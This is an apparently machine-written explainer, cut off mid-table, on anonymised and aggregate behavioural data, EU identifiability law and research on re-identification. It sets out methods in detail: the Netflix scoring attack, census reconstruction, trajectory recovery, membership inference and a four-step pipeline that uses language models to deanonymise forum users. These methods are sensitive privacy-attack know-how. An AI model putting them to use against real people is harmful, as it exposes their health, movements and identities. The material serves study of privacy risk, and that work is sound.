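# Anonymous and Aggregate Behavioural Data as an Input to AI Decision Systems

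## What aggregate behavioural data is and how AI systems use it

Behavioural data is records of what people do, such as their movements, purchases, clicks, searches and, more recently, conversations with chatbots. Shops, banks, phone networks, websites and public agencies collect it in their ordinary work. Many of them remove the names, or combine the records into counts and averages, and use the result to train and tune decision systems. A decision system is a model, run by one organisation, whose outputs determine or influence what happens to many people, such as the prices they see online, the order of posts in their feeds, whether they get a loan, or which streets the police patrol.

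Most privacy law protects people only while someone could identify them from the data. Once nobody can, an organisation is largely free to keep the data, combine it with other data, sell it and build models from it. Whether that is harmless depends on the data's form and what the organisation does with it.

### One shopping history in four forms

Anna Keller, an invented customer in Vermont, buys three things from a large online shop in March. The shop can record her purchases in any of these forms.

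| Form | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Named | Anna Keller, 14 Mill Lane, Vermont. 4 March: glucose test strips, $24. 9 March: sugar-free chocolate, $6. 21 March: left-handed tin opener, $13. |
| Pseudonymised | Customer 7F3K, Vermont, with the same three purchases. A separate file links 7F3K to Anna Keller. |
| Nameless | A customer in Vermont. March: glucose test strips, sugar-free chocolate, left-handed tin opener. No code, no linking file. |
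| Aggregate | Vermont, March: 412 customers bought glucose test strips, and 157 of them also bought sugar-free chocolate. |

The named, pseudonymised and nameless versions are all record-level data, meaning each person has a separate entry. Anna's three purchases make up one record, even if they fill three rows of a table, because the shop knows they belong to the same person.

In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the name, and someone still holds the means to turn the code back into the name. When the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on the technique, it explained that such data therefore counts as personal data where additional information could link it to a person (EDPB, 2025). Personal data is the EU's legal term for information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.

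Anonymisation means processing data until the chance of identifying anyone in it is insignificant, and deleting names doesn't guarantee this. Suppose only one customer in Vermont bought a left-handed tin opener that month, and the same customer also bought glucose strips. A neighbour who has seen the tin opener could find the record and learn about the strips.

Aggregate data describes groups and has no individual entries. Anna is counted in both the 412 and the 157, but the file has no entry for her.

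Real files look much like the invented one. In *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024) published more than 1.8 million purchases made by 5,027 American Amazon customers from 2018 to 2022, roughly 360 per person. According to a later analysis of the same data, *Evaluating Amazon effects and the limited impact of COVID-19*, each row holds the order date, the product's code, title, price, quantity and category, and the state to which Amazon shipped it. A response ID replaces the customer's name and links each purchase to one customer and to that customer's answers about themselves. These customers had agreed to publication. Companies routinely hold similar histories, and Berke and colleagues note that companies now collect them at a higher rate than the public agencies that run government spending surveys.

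### From collection to decision

An organisation collects data on purchases or other behaviour, anonymises or aggregates it, and trains a model on it. It then keeps or sells both the data and the model. The organisation or a buyer uses the model to make decisions about a particular person, a place or a whole population.

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), a Visa paper on card payments, shows how collected data is used in training. It starts from a raw log with one row per payment, which records the time, card number, issuing bank, card type, merchant and amount. Rows from different cards are mixed together, so the researchers group them by card and sort them by time to produce a history for each card. The model reads each history from the beginning and, at every payment, predicts the next one, including which of more than 150 million merchants will receive it. Training compares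 each prediction with the actual payment and adjusts the model to reduce the error. This procedure does not need the cardholder's name, because any code that stays the same from one payment to the next is enough to link a card's payments.

Models can also be trained on behavioural data without names. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) ran about 600 training experiments on a corpus of searches, product views, clicks and purchases from a real retail business. Each example was a sequence of 256 events, with details such as the merchant, device, price and time, and the model again learned to predict the next event. Brüel Gabrielsson describes the corpus as anonymised, but that description alone does not establish whether anyone could be identified, because timed sequences of 256 actions are still record-level data and much of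 the corpus consists of rare actions that appear only once or twice in training.

Companies now commonly use models of this kind. Developers call them foundation models because they train one large model on general behaviour and then adapt it to many tasks. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes a family of them that the financial company Revolut trained on customers' transactions, their movements through the app and the company's communications with them. These models have up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In advertising, *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes a model that the company Teads trained on browsing histories and used to predict clicks. Its introduction describes such models as standard in industrial recommender systems.

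After training, the organisation owns both the data and the model, and can keep, share or sell either without the other. Yeh and colleagues used their model to turn each card's transaction history into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. They passed the embeddings to a recommendation system, whose performance roughly doubled. They point out that systems that use the embeddings don't need the raw transactions. A company could therefore restrict access to its records, or delete them, and still use what the model had learned from them.

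An organisation applies a model to a person by feeding in whatever it knows about them and acting on the output. The person need not have contributed any data. At Teads, a significant share of requests come with no browsing history, and the system must still return something useful using only patterns in other people's behaviour. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describe a bank that studies an anonymised file of old loans and finds that people with a certain combination of attributes tend not to repay. The bank then marks a new applicant with those attributes as a high risk, although the applicant was never in the file. In the EDPB's view, this does not by itself stop the old file from being anonymous.

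A model or a statistic can also be used to change conditions for everyone in an area, or everyone who uses a service, without looking at individuals. The shop in the example might see its Vermont figures and raise the price of test strips across the state. Anna would then pay more, and so would a customer who moved there last week and does not appear in the data.

These systems are consequential because they are centralised. One organisation pools the data of many people, and its choices about what the model should do affect everyone the system serves. Yeh and colleagues report that Visa processes more than 300 billion transactions a year from over 4 billion card credentials, in more than 200 countries, and runs over a hundred machine-learning models on data from its network. One of its services decides whether a payment goes through when the cardholder's own bank is unavailable. If Visa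 made that model slightly stricter, customers of many different banks would have their cards refused, though none of those banks had chosen the change. A system is centralised in this sense if a single party sets its objective, even if that party is not a monopoly and the data is stored on many computers.

### Three descriptions of people in Rome

The legal scholar Przemysław Pałka, in *Harmed While Anonymous* (2023), uses three short descriptions to show where the law draws its line.

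Data about people can take three forms. A nameless profile describes one person without identifying them, such as a gay Catholic vegan in Rome, aged between 25 and 35, who likes rap and follows liberal politicians on Twitter. A named record identifies a person, such as Giovanni dell'Esempio, who lives in Rome, and includes his social security number. A statistic describes a group, such as the percentages of people in Rome aged 25 to 35 who follow liberal politicians on Twitter and are likely to be vegan, gay or Catholic.

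Only the sentence about Giovanni is plainly personal data, although it reveals almost nothing about him. The nameless profile covers politics, religion and sexual orientation, but it appears to fall outside the definition because it points to nobody in particular. Information counts as personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, however trivial or intimate it is.

A profile may or may not describe an identifiable person, depending on how many people fit it. Pałka concedes that it does if exactly one person in Rome fits it. The EDPB makes the same point with a street scene in which many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Each attribute added to a profile can reduce the number of people who fit it.

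The statistic stays outside the definition however anyone uses it, but a company can still apply it to Giovanni. If the company knows his age, his city and whom he follows, it can look up the percentages and treat him as probably gay or probably Catholic. It is then judging him as the bank judges its loan applicant, by a pattern drawn from other people.

EU law classifies such cases by what can be called the identifiability test. Information is personal data if it relates to a living person whom someone could distinguish from others, and so treat differently, by means reasonably likely to be used. It is anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice because identifying the person would be impossible, be illegal, or take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

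The EDPB's draft guidelines, published for consultation in July 2026, add that the answer can depend on who holds the data. The pseudonymised file may be personal data for the shop that keeps the key but anonymous for a buyer who has no way to obtain the key. The definition looks fairly secure for now. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that member states want to keep it unchanged in the current revision of the EU's digital laws.

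### Disclosure and detrimental use

Pałka divides the harm data can do to people into two kinds. Unwanted disclosure happens when information about someone reaches others against that person's will, as when a company tells a user's friends which websites the user visits, or a thief copies the company's database. Detrimental use happens when an organisation uses data it already controls to someone's disadvantage. Pałka's examples are manipulation, discrimination in access to goods or jobs, higher prices for people whom a model predicts will pay them, and feeds that hold users' attention but harm their mental health.

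A platform that leaked its users' secrets would lose users, so it mostly shares their interest in preventing disclosure, although security costs money. Detrimental use, however, is often profitable. A platform earns more when people scroll for longer, whether or not they later regret it, and even if no one at the company wishes them harm. Pałka's contrast is slightly too simple, since a business that sells records earns money by disclosing them, but it holds well enough for companies that make their money from advertising or sales.

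Disclosing data harms a person only if they can be identified, so a search history that nobody can connect to anyone embarrasses no one. Data can be used to people's detriment even when no one is identifiable, which Pałka explains by dividing data analysis into generating knowledge and applying it.

Analysts generate knowledge from behavioural data by asking statistical questions, such as which characteristics correlate with a willingness to pay more, or what interval between notifications keeps people in an app the longest. They can answer these questions just as well after deleting every name, phone number and internet address from the database. Some of the resulting knowledge applies generally. For example, once a company has found the most profitable interval between notifications, it can set that interval for all its users without singling anyone out. Discrimination can also work without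 identities, because a system can sort people by sex or race using only that attribute or something that correlates with it, such as the pages a person follows.

Applying knowledge to one individual is harder to do anonymously, because a particular person has to see a particular advertisement or price. Pałka imagines a platform that splits into two companies. The first runs the accounts, gives each user a random number, removes everything identifying from the behavioural records and passes them on. The second finds the patterns, decides what the user with each number should see, and sends its decisions back. The first company then shows each user the chosen advertisement or price without knowing why it was chosen. The second company has therefore shaped what users see without handling personal data.

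That last claim now looks doubtful in Europe. The EDPB considers an advertising firm that receives from websites only the pages visited and a pseudonym derived from the technical settings of each visitor's device, without names, emails or internet addresses. The firm uses the pseudonyms to profile visitors and choose their advertisements. The EDPB concludes that the firm has identified the visitors, because it can tell them apart and treat them differently. Pałka's second company does much the same with its random numbers. If the EDPB's reading prevails, the law covers more of the individual route than Pałka expected, but still doesn't cover the statistical work or its general application.

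Pałka shows that harm without identification is possible, but says little about how often it happens or how bad it is. The argument covers only companies, although police can use anonymous statistics to decide where to send patrols, just as shops can use them to set prices. Pałka also proposes a wider category for policymakers, "data about humans", whose value depends on how much harm the current category misses.

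The evidence therefore has to show which harms arise when anonymisation fails and someone works out that the customer with the tin opener is Anna Keller. It also has to show which harms remain when anonymisation works perfectly and nobody could ever find her in the file.

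## Re-identifying people in records without names

Re-identification means working out which person a nameless record belongs to. An outsider can usually do this by matching the record to facts they know about the person, without breaking a code. Anna Keller's neighbour could find her record by knowing that she had bought a tin opener, because no other customer in the file had bought one. The risk therefore depends on how easily an outsider can learn such facts and how many people in the file share them.

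### Why a few facts are enough

One bit of information halves the number of people a record could belong to. Halving a group of eight billion 33 times leaves one person, so about 33 bits are enough to identify anyone alive. A fact that is true of one person in a thousand supplies ten bits.

*Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes Vanessa Teague's search for her own record in a file of medical bills. The Australian government had published 30 years of bills for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, with codes in place of names. The file contained 17,310 women born in the same year as Teague, so her sex and year of birth supplied about seven bits of identifying information. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she had, which supplied another eight bits, and 23 of the 59 lived in her state. None of the 23 matched the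 exact birthdays of her children, so Teague was not in the file. If she had been, a stranger could have found her medical history using the kind of facts that appear on a Wikipedia page.

A few entries from a record of someone's movements can single them out, because each entry combines a place with a time. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of phone records for one and a half million people. The records showed each person's location by the hour, to the nearest antenna, and four of these points were enough to single out 95% of them. The share is lower where people use their phones less. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports a share of nearly 75% in Shenzhen, which had far fewer frequent callers than the United States.

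Purchases can identify people in much the same way. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) analysed three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. In their example, someone searches the file for Scott, knowing that he went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. Only one person in the file did both, so the searcher can read all of Scott's other payments. Across the whole file, the shop and day of four randomly chosen payments were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the approximate price of each payment as well raised the chance of success by 22% on average. Women were somewhat easier to single out than men, and people with high incomes easier than people with low ones, mainly because of how they divided their time between shops.

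### Why k-anonymity fails on long records

The classic defence is k-anonymity. The publisher of a file first decides which attributes an outsider might know, such as age, sex and postcode. These are called quasi-identifiers. The publisher then blurs or deletes values until at least *k* records share each combination of quasi-identifiers in the file. If *k* is five, an outsider who knows all of Anna's quasi-identifiers will find at least five matching records and can't tell which is hers.

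A table can reveal private information even when *k*-anonymity works as intended. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology* (Sondeck and Laurent, 2025) gives an example of a small hospital table with *k* = 3. One group consists of three African men in their twenties, all with colds. Anyone who knows that a particular man of this description is in the table learns his diagnosis without working out which of the three he is.

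Behavioural data causes a more basic problem, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every yes-or-no attribute. Ten products that a customer may or may not have bought allow 1,024 different shopping histories, and thirty products allow more than a billion. A large online shop sells millions of products, so hardly any two customers have similar histories. The shop could create groups of five only by merging or deleting products until the file was of little use. Even deleting only the rare products would remove most of the purchases, because there are so many of these products.

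The publisher also can't tell which attributes are quasi-identifiers. The tin opener identifies Anna to a neighbour who has seen it, while a pharmacist might recognise her by the test strips, which she would most like to keep private.

*Unique in the shopping mall* tested how well blurring payment records protects people from re-identification. The researchers replaced exact days with 15-day periods, single shops with clusters of 350, and exact prices with wide bands, so a payment of $15.13 became "between $5 and $16". Four payments then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%, so an outsider could compensate for the blurring by collecting more facts.

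### The Netflix attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict ratings. It had removed the names, and it told contestants that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify their own records reliably. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that strangers could identify subscribers in the data.

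Their attack starts with auxiliary data, meaning whatever the attacker already knows about the target. This might be a handful of films that a colleague mentioned at work, with a rough idea of when she watched them and whether she liked them. The attacker compares this list with every record in the file and gives each record a score:

score = sum over the known films of (weight of the film × similarity of the rating and date)

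The similarity is greatest when the rating and date both match exactly, and it shrinks as the differences grow. A wrong guess therefore lowers the right record's score without ruling it out. Each film's weight is 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it), so obscure films count for more. A film that 100 people rated has 2.5 times the weight of one that 100,000 people rated.

Some record will always have the highest score, even if the target isn't in the file. The attacker therefore accepts the best match only if its score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. To test this rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov removed the target's record and ran the attack again. It usually found no match, which was correct.

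An attacker who had a list of eight films, two of them wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks could single out 99% of records. Two films with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, an attacker who was right about six of eight films outside the 500 most popular could still single out 84%.

Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried the attack with real auxiliary data, the public ratings of a few dozen IMDb users. They matched two of these people to records in the Netflix file. The best-matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second best, whereas the gap was no more than two for nearly everyone else. One of the two had rated films about politics, religion and homosexuality on Netflix, and these opinions could not be inferred from his public ratings. Nobody confirmed the two identifications, and the sample was too small to estimate what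 share of IMDb users the attack would identify.

A larger file offers little protection because the number of facts an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the file's size. Suppose an unrelated record agrees with any one known fact with probability *p*. It agrees with *m* randomly chosen facts with probability *p*<sup>*m*</sup>, so a file of *N* records contains about *N* × *p*<sup>*m*</sup> false matches. If *p* is one in ten, eight facts leave about 80 false matches among eight billion records, and ten facts leave fewer than one.

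### Unique in the file or unique in the country

The card study found people who were unique among 1.1 million cardholders, but they may not have been unique in their country. *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2015) supports a comment in *Science* that raised this objection. If someone else made the same four purchases as Scott and only one of them is in the file, the record that seems to be Scott's may be the other person's.

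*On re-identification not really unique in the shopping mall*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a simulation of 22 million cardholders in which 90% of people in a 5% sample could look unique even when fewer than 1% of the population were unique. To see why, suppose that each pattern of purchases belongs to exactly three people, so that nobody is unique. A person in a 5% sample looks unique if the other two are missing from it, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

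The objection is correct, but it is less reassuring than it seems. In this example, an attacker who picks the one matching record has a one-in-three chance of being right and may need only one more fact to be certain.

Sánchez and colleagues also used k-anonymity to protect an artificial set of card records, and offered this as evidence that proper anonymisation works. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”*, replied that the artificial data did not resemble real behavioural records, on which the method fails. Their argument is stronger on this point, for the reasons given above.

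The Australian medical file illustrates the sampling problem. Culnane and colleagues took facts about 43 births, injuries and operations from news stories and other public sources. They found a unique match for seven, but estimated that only three or four of those were right. In another case they were fairly confident that they had found a senator who had once had tuberculosis, because the test for it is so rare. National statistics then showed that four men in his age group had taken the test in his state at about that time, and the match turned out to be false. For 4,919 records in the file, however, the same statistics showed that only one person in the relevant state, month and age group had received the treatment described, so anyone who knew one of those patients could be certain of the match.

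Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, used an incomplete file to estimate how likely it is that a particular person's combination of attributes is unique in the whole population. Their model learns from the file how common each attribute is and which attributes tend to occur together. They tested it on 210 populations, and it scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They estimate that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any file, though an attacker would have to know all 15.

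Some files cover nearly everyone, so no sampling problem arises. In 2018 the Australian state of Victoria gave contestants in a data science competition three years of journeys on 15 million public transport cards. The release appears to have included every tap on Melbourne's trains and trams. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019), in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, found their own cards from two journeys each. They also found the card of an acquaintance who had once boarded a tram with one of them after a seminar. Four cards had touched on at that stop within seconds of the researcher's. The researchers could rule out two because they were concession cards and a third because it had hardly any journeys. The remaining card was the acquaintance's, and it revealed his travel history. An abusive former partner could have done the same. The researchers also identified a member of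 the state parliament, who agreed to serve as an example, from his tweets about trains, and three tweets would have been enough.

### Predicting success in larger populations

Researchers usually test an identification method on thousands of people, but an attacker may have to search among millions. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, predict how the success rate falls as the population grows. If four people share the facts an attacker knows, a guess among them is right a quarter of the time. The average of this chance over everyone is the share of people the method identifies correctly, which they call correctness.

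Their formula needs only two numbers besides the size of the population. One is entropy, the average amount of information in the facts the attacker knows. The other describes how the population is split between rare and common patterns. Once both numbers are fitted to tests on small groups, the formula predicts results for larger ones. For instance, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 should identify about 21% in a group of 10,000.

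Rocher and colleagues checked the formula against 476 sets of results. When they used it to predict success in a population ten times larger than the one tested, the typical error was about 4 percentage points for data such as shopping baskets and phone calls, and about 10 points for machine-learning methods that work from approximate information.

The results also show that the 33-bit rule is only a rough guide, because it assumes that all patterns are equally common. In a world population of 7.5 billion, facts carrying 40 bits on average could identify 99% of people or only 45%, depending on how unevenly people are spread across the patterns.

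Some methods scale much better than others. According to the formula, one face recognition system could pick the right person out of everyone on Earth from a single photograph 62% of the time. Methods that recognise people by their writing style, or by whom they phone, lose accuracy quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. Rocher and colleagues point out that a low average does not prove safety, because if a method finds only 5% of people, those people are still identified.

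### Language models as investigators

The Netflix attack needed a table of films, ratings and dates. Most of what people write online has no such structure, and connecting an anonymous account to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to do this work.

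Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It was wrong about 25 and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on people whose names they did not know. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts in which an AI interviewed 125 scientists about their work, and the researchers used the 33 in which scientists discussed their past research. The model named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the matches correct. They had to check them by hand, so the true number is uncertain. Even redacted chatbot conversations can therefore contain enough detail to identify the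 speaker.

To search among many more candidates, Lermen and colleagues built a procedure with four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads a person's posts and summarises the revealing details, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then finds the candidates closest to the target, for example the nearest 100 out of 89,000.
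3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the most likely candidate from this shortlist, and a stronger one checks whether the details really fit.
4. **Calibrate.** The procedure rates its confidence in each match and gives no answer when the rating is too low.

The last two steps serve the same purpose as Narayanan and Shmatikov's gap between the best and second-best matches. A stricter threshold raises precision, the share of the procedure's answers that are right. It also lowers recall, the share of people with a true match whom the procedure finds. The table shows recall at 99% precision.

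| Task | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with a Netflix-style method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to their comments in specialist ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match Reddit users' comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

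In the first task, search alone achieved 4.4%, so most of the success came from the models' reasoning about the shortlist. The film task was hard because the procedure could use only opinions about films, and half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At a looser 90% precision, recall rose from 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

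Recall fell only slowly as the candidate pool grew. At 90% precision, the procedure found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. If the trend continues, it would find about 45% among a million. This decline is much slower than Rocher and colleagues predicted for writing style, probably because the models rely mainly on what people write about.

These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Anyone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to stay anonymous, and may reveal more in other posts. The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. But more reasoning effort improved the results, so stronger models will probably do better.

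### Which objections still hold

The sampling objection still applies to any single match, because the target may not be among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their procedure would still find 9% of those who did, and 90% of the matches it made would be correct. That estimate is fragile because it requires the procedure to wrongly match only about one in a million of the people who have no counterpart, and the test included just 5,000 such people. The sampling objection is much weaker when a file covers nearly everyone, or when the attacker knows that the target is in it.

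Another objection is that few real attacks have come to light. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) collected the known cases. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, the review found only six attacks on health data, mainly by researchers who wanted to show that re-identification was possible. Only one of the six involved data that the publisher had prepared to a recognised standard, and that attack succeeded for about 13 people in 100,000. A *Correction* (2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all the co-authors did consulting work on de-identification, which gave them an interest in the answer but does not make their count wrong.

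The low success rate is good evidence about health records prepared to that standard, but little evidence about long histories of purchases or movements. A count of published attacks also misses unpublished ones. Culnane and colleagues describe how a health insurer could have used the Australian medical file. An insurer knows much of what its customers' treatment cost. Of the 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique yearly total of government payments. The insurer could have matched these totals to its own customers and read decades of their medical history, probably without the customers ever finding out.

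An attempt to re-identify someone now costs a few dollars, whereas an investigator once had to spend hours on each target. The objection that re-identification takes too much skill and effort to be worthwhile against ordinary people was reasonable then, but it has since weakened more than any other objection.

Restricting access remains a sound defence. If approved researchers may use a file only on a secure system that blocks other data, an attacker cannot compare it with outside information. This does not help once a company has sold the file or put it online.

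A publisher can also avoid releasing individual records. In 2016 the transport authority of New South Wales published travel data much like Victoria's, but gave only the number of taps at each place every 15 minutes, with small random changes to the totals. Nobody could follow a card from one journey to the next, which protected passengers but also prevented researchers from studying their trips.

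## Recovering individuals from totals and averages

Even when only totals are published, subtracting one from another can reveal an individual's entry. In an example from the EDPB's draft guidelines, a company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000 a year. Its internal reports show that it employs six engineers, and that five of them make up the Product Engineering team, whose salaries total €480,000. Anyone who sees the published total and the internal reports can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, although no document lists an individual salary.

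This technique is called differencing. It reveals the salary because the two groups differ by only one person. A rule against publishing figures for groups of fewer than five would not have prevented it, because the two totals cover six and five people.

Counts can also expose everyone in a group at once. In another EDPB example, a line manager learns how many team members gave the company's culture each score from 1 to 5. If the whole team took part and nobody gave a score above 3, the manager knows that every member is critical of the culture.

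### Solving for the records

Each published total is an equation in which the individual records are the unknowns. If the engineers' salaries are *a* to *f*, the company has revealed that:

*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e* + *f* = 550,000

*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e* = 480,000

These equations determine *f* but not the other five salaries. Six totals for suitably different groups would determine all six salaries. Recovering individual records from published statistics in this way is called reconstruction.

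In 2003 the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim proved that adding small errors to every total does not prevent reconstruction if the publisher answers enough questions. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, sets out the short proof.

Suppose a database records whether each of 1,000 people has diabetes. For every possible group of these people, the publisher releases a count of those with diabetes that is within 10 of the true number. An attacker goes through every possible list of 1,000 yeses and noes until one fits all the published counts to within 10. At least one list must fit, because the true one does.

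Any list the attacker finds must be almost right. The publisher has answered a question about every group, including the group of exactly those people who have diabetes, though the attacker doesn't know who they are. For that group, the published answer is within 10 of the true count, and the count on the attacker's list is within 10 of the published answer, so the list misses at most 20 people with diabetes. By the same reasoning, it wrongly marks at most 20 people as having diabetes, so at most 40 of its 1,000 entries are wrong. In general, if every answer is off by at most a share α of the number of entries, the attacker gets at most a share 4α of the entries wrong.

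Dwork and colleagues report that, to recover individuals' data, attackers need to ask only about as many questions as there are people, provided that the errors in the answers are well below the square root of that number (about 32 for 1,000 people). They don't have to ask about every possible group, which would be impossible in practice because 1,000 people can form 2<sup>1000</sup> groups.

A publisher therefore cannot use a table to answer every question accurately and still keep the records secret, so it has to choose which questions to answer well. The same limit applies to synthetic data, or artificial records generated to have the same statistics as real ones. It can also apply to models. Dwork and colleagues point out that the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple predictive model, amount to equations about the records used to fit it.

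The EDPB likewise treats AI models and synthetic data as a form of aggregate data. Someone who knows a few facts about a person can enter them into a model as a query or prompt, and may get back a new fact from that person's record. The proof gives no estimate of how often this works on a large behavioural model, so it has to be tested case by case.

### The 2010 US census

The largest known reconstruction used the tables of the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, or nearly 500 per person. Most described single census blocks, the Bureau's smallest geographic areas, some of which had only one resident.

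Before making the tables, the Bureau had swapped the locations of some households to protect the records. It still considered the swapped file too revealing to publish. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), many of whom worked or had worked for the Bureau, set out to rebuild that file from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables.

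Some blocks could be reconstructed without a computer. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. The table on race shows that this person was White, a second table shows that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic. Combining the three tables gives his record, which no single table contains.

For larger blocks, software treats the number of residents of each type as an unknown whole number and each published count as an equation. In one Alabama block with 16 residents, exactly one set of 16 records satisfies all the equations. It contains only one man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows that a neighbour is that age can look up his race and ethnicity.

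An attacker can check whether a solution is unique without seeing any confidential data. The software looks for the two solutions that differ the most, and if they are identical, there is only one. Abowd and colleagues found a single solution for 70% of inhabited blocks, where 97 million people lived. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the Bureau's file.

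They then tested whether an attacker could attach names to the records. In the fully solved blocks, they looked at 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block. An attacker who knew these people's sex, age and where they lived could infer their census answers on race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, had disputed an earlier claim by the Bureau's researchers that they could re-identify 179 million people. Muralidhar argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns different identities to the records, so a single reconstruction proves little. The uniqueness check resolves this objection for 97 million people, but only partly for the rest, because some of their records vary from one solution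 to another.

Other critics, whom Abowd and colleagues cite, say the method is no better than guessing. That is fair for a block where everyone is White, since anyone could guess a resident's race without the census, but not for the 3.4 million people for whom guessing the block's most common answer would always be wrong.

The experiment therefore proves that the tables revealed much of a file the Bureau had meant to keep secret. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the recovered file was the swapped one, with some households in the wrong place, and it gave most adults' ages only in bands. Neighbours also often know each other's race already. Abowd and colleagues reply that reconstruction could reveal more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted, but they did not attempt this.

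### Recovering paths from crowd counts

Behavioural data, unlike a census, follows people over time, so an attacker can also exploit the regularity of their habits. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, started with the movements of 100,000 phone customers over one week and 15,500 app users over two weeks, all in a major Chinese city. They reduced these to half-hourly counts of people near each mobile phone mast, then tried to recover the individual paths from the counts alone.

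Their method has three steps:

1. **Night.** Most people are asleep, so the method assumes that each person stays put, and links them to the nearest available position in the next half-hour.
2. **Day.** The method assumes that people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed, so the predicted position is the current position + (current position − previous position). It then matches everyone to the actual counts in the way that makes the total distance from the predictions as small as possible.
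3. **From day to day.** The method joins each day's path to the path on the next day that visits the most similar mix of places.

Xu and colleagues recovered 91% of the positions of the app's users and 73% of those of the phone customers. The recovered paths had no names, but the two most visited places, usually home and work, were enough to single out more than 95% of them. When the counts covered whole districts instead of smaller areas, accuracy for phone customers rose to 89%, probably because movements between districts are more predictable, but the two most visited districts singled out only 62% of paths.

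These figures are probably too high. The method needs exact counts that include the same people in every half-hour, which few real releases would provide. Where a person had no recorded position, the researchers filled the gap by assuming steady movement in a straight line. The phone customers had an average of 261 records each in a week of 336 half-hours, so at least 22% of their positions were filled in this way. A method that predicts such movement should do well on these positions. In a separate test of how accuracy changes with the number of people, Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of only about 50% for 100,000 customers.

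*Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the method and tested it on public data. It recovered at most 41% of positions for groups of about 40 people in Beijing. An improved version reached 54% there, but no more than 32% for taxis in Porto. The paper concluded that the original results were exaggerated but the risk was real. Its data was not ideal, because taxis don't follow a commuter's routine and the Beijing records needed heavy editing to make them complete.

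### Working out who was counted

An attacker may only try to learn whether a particular person is in the data, an attack called membership inference. If the counts describe the movements of people with Alzheimer's disease, learning that someone is included reveals that person's diagnosis.

Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, tested this on the 10,000 most heavily used travel cards in a month of London public transport data. They formed groups of travellers, half of which included a chosen target, and counted how many members of each group used each station each hour. They trained a model on example groups to detect the target's presence from these counts, then tested it on new counts. The table shows the model's average score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

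| What the attacker already has | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
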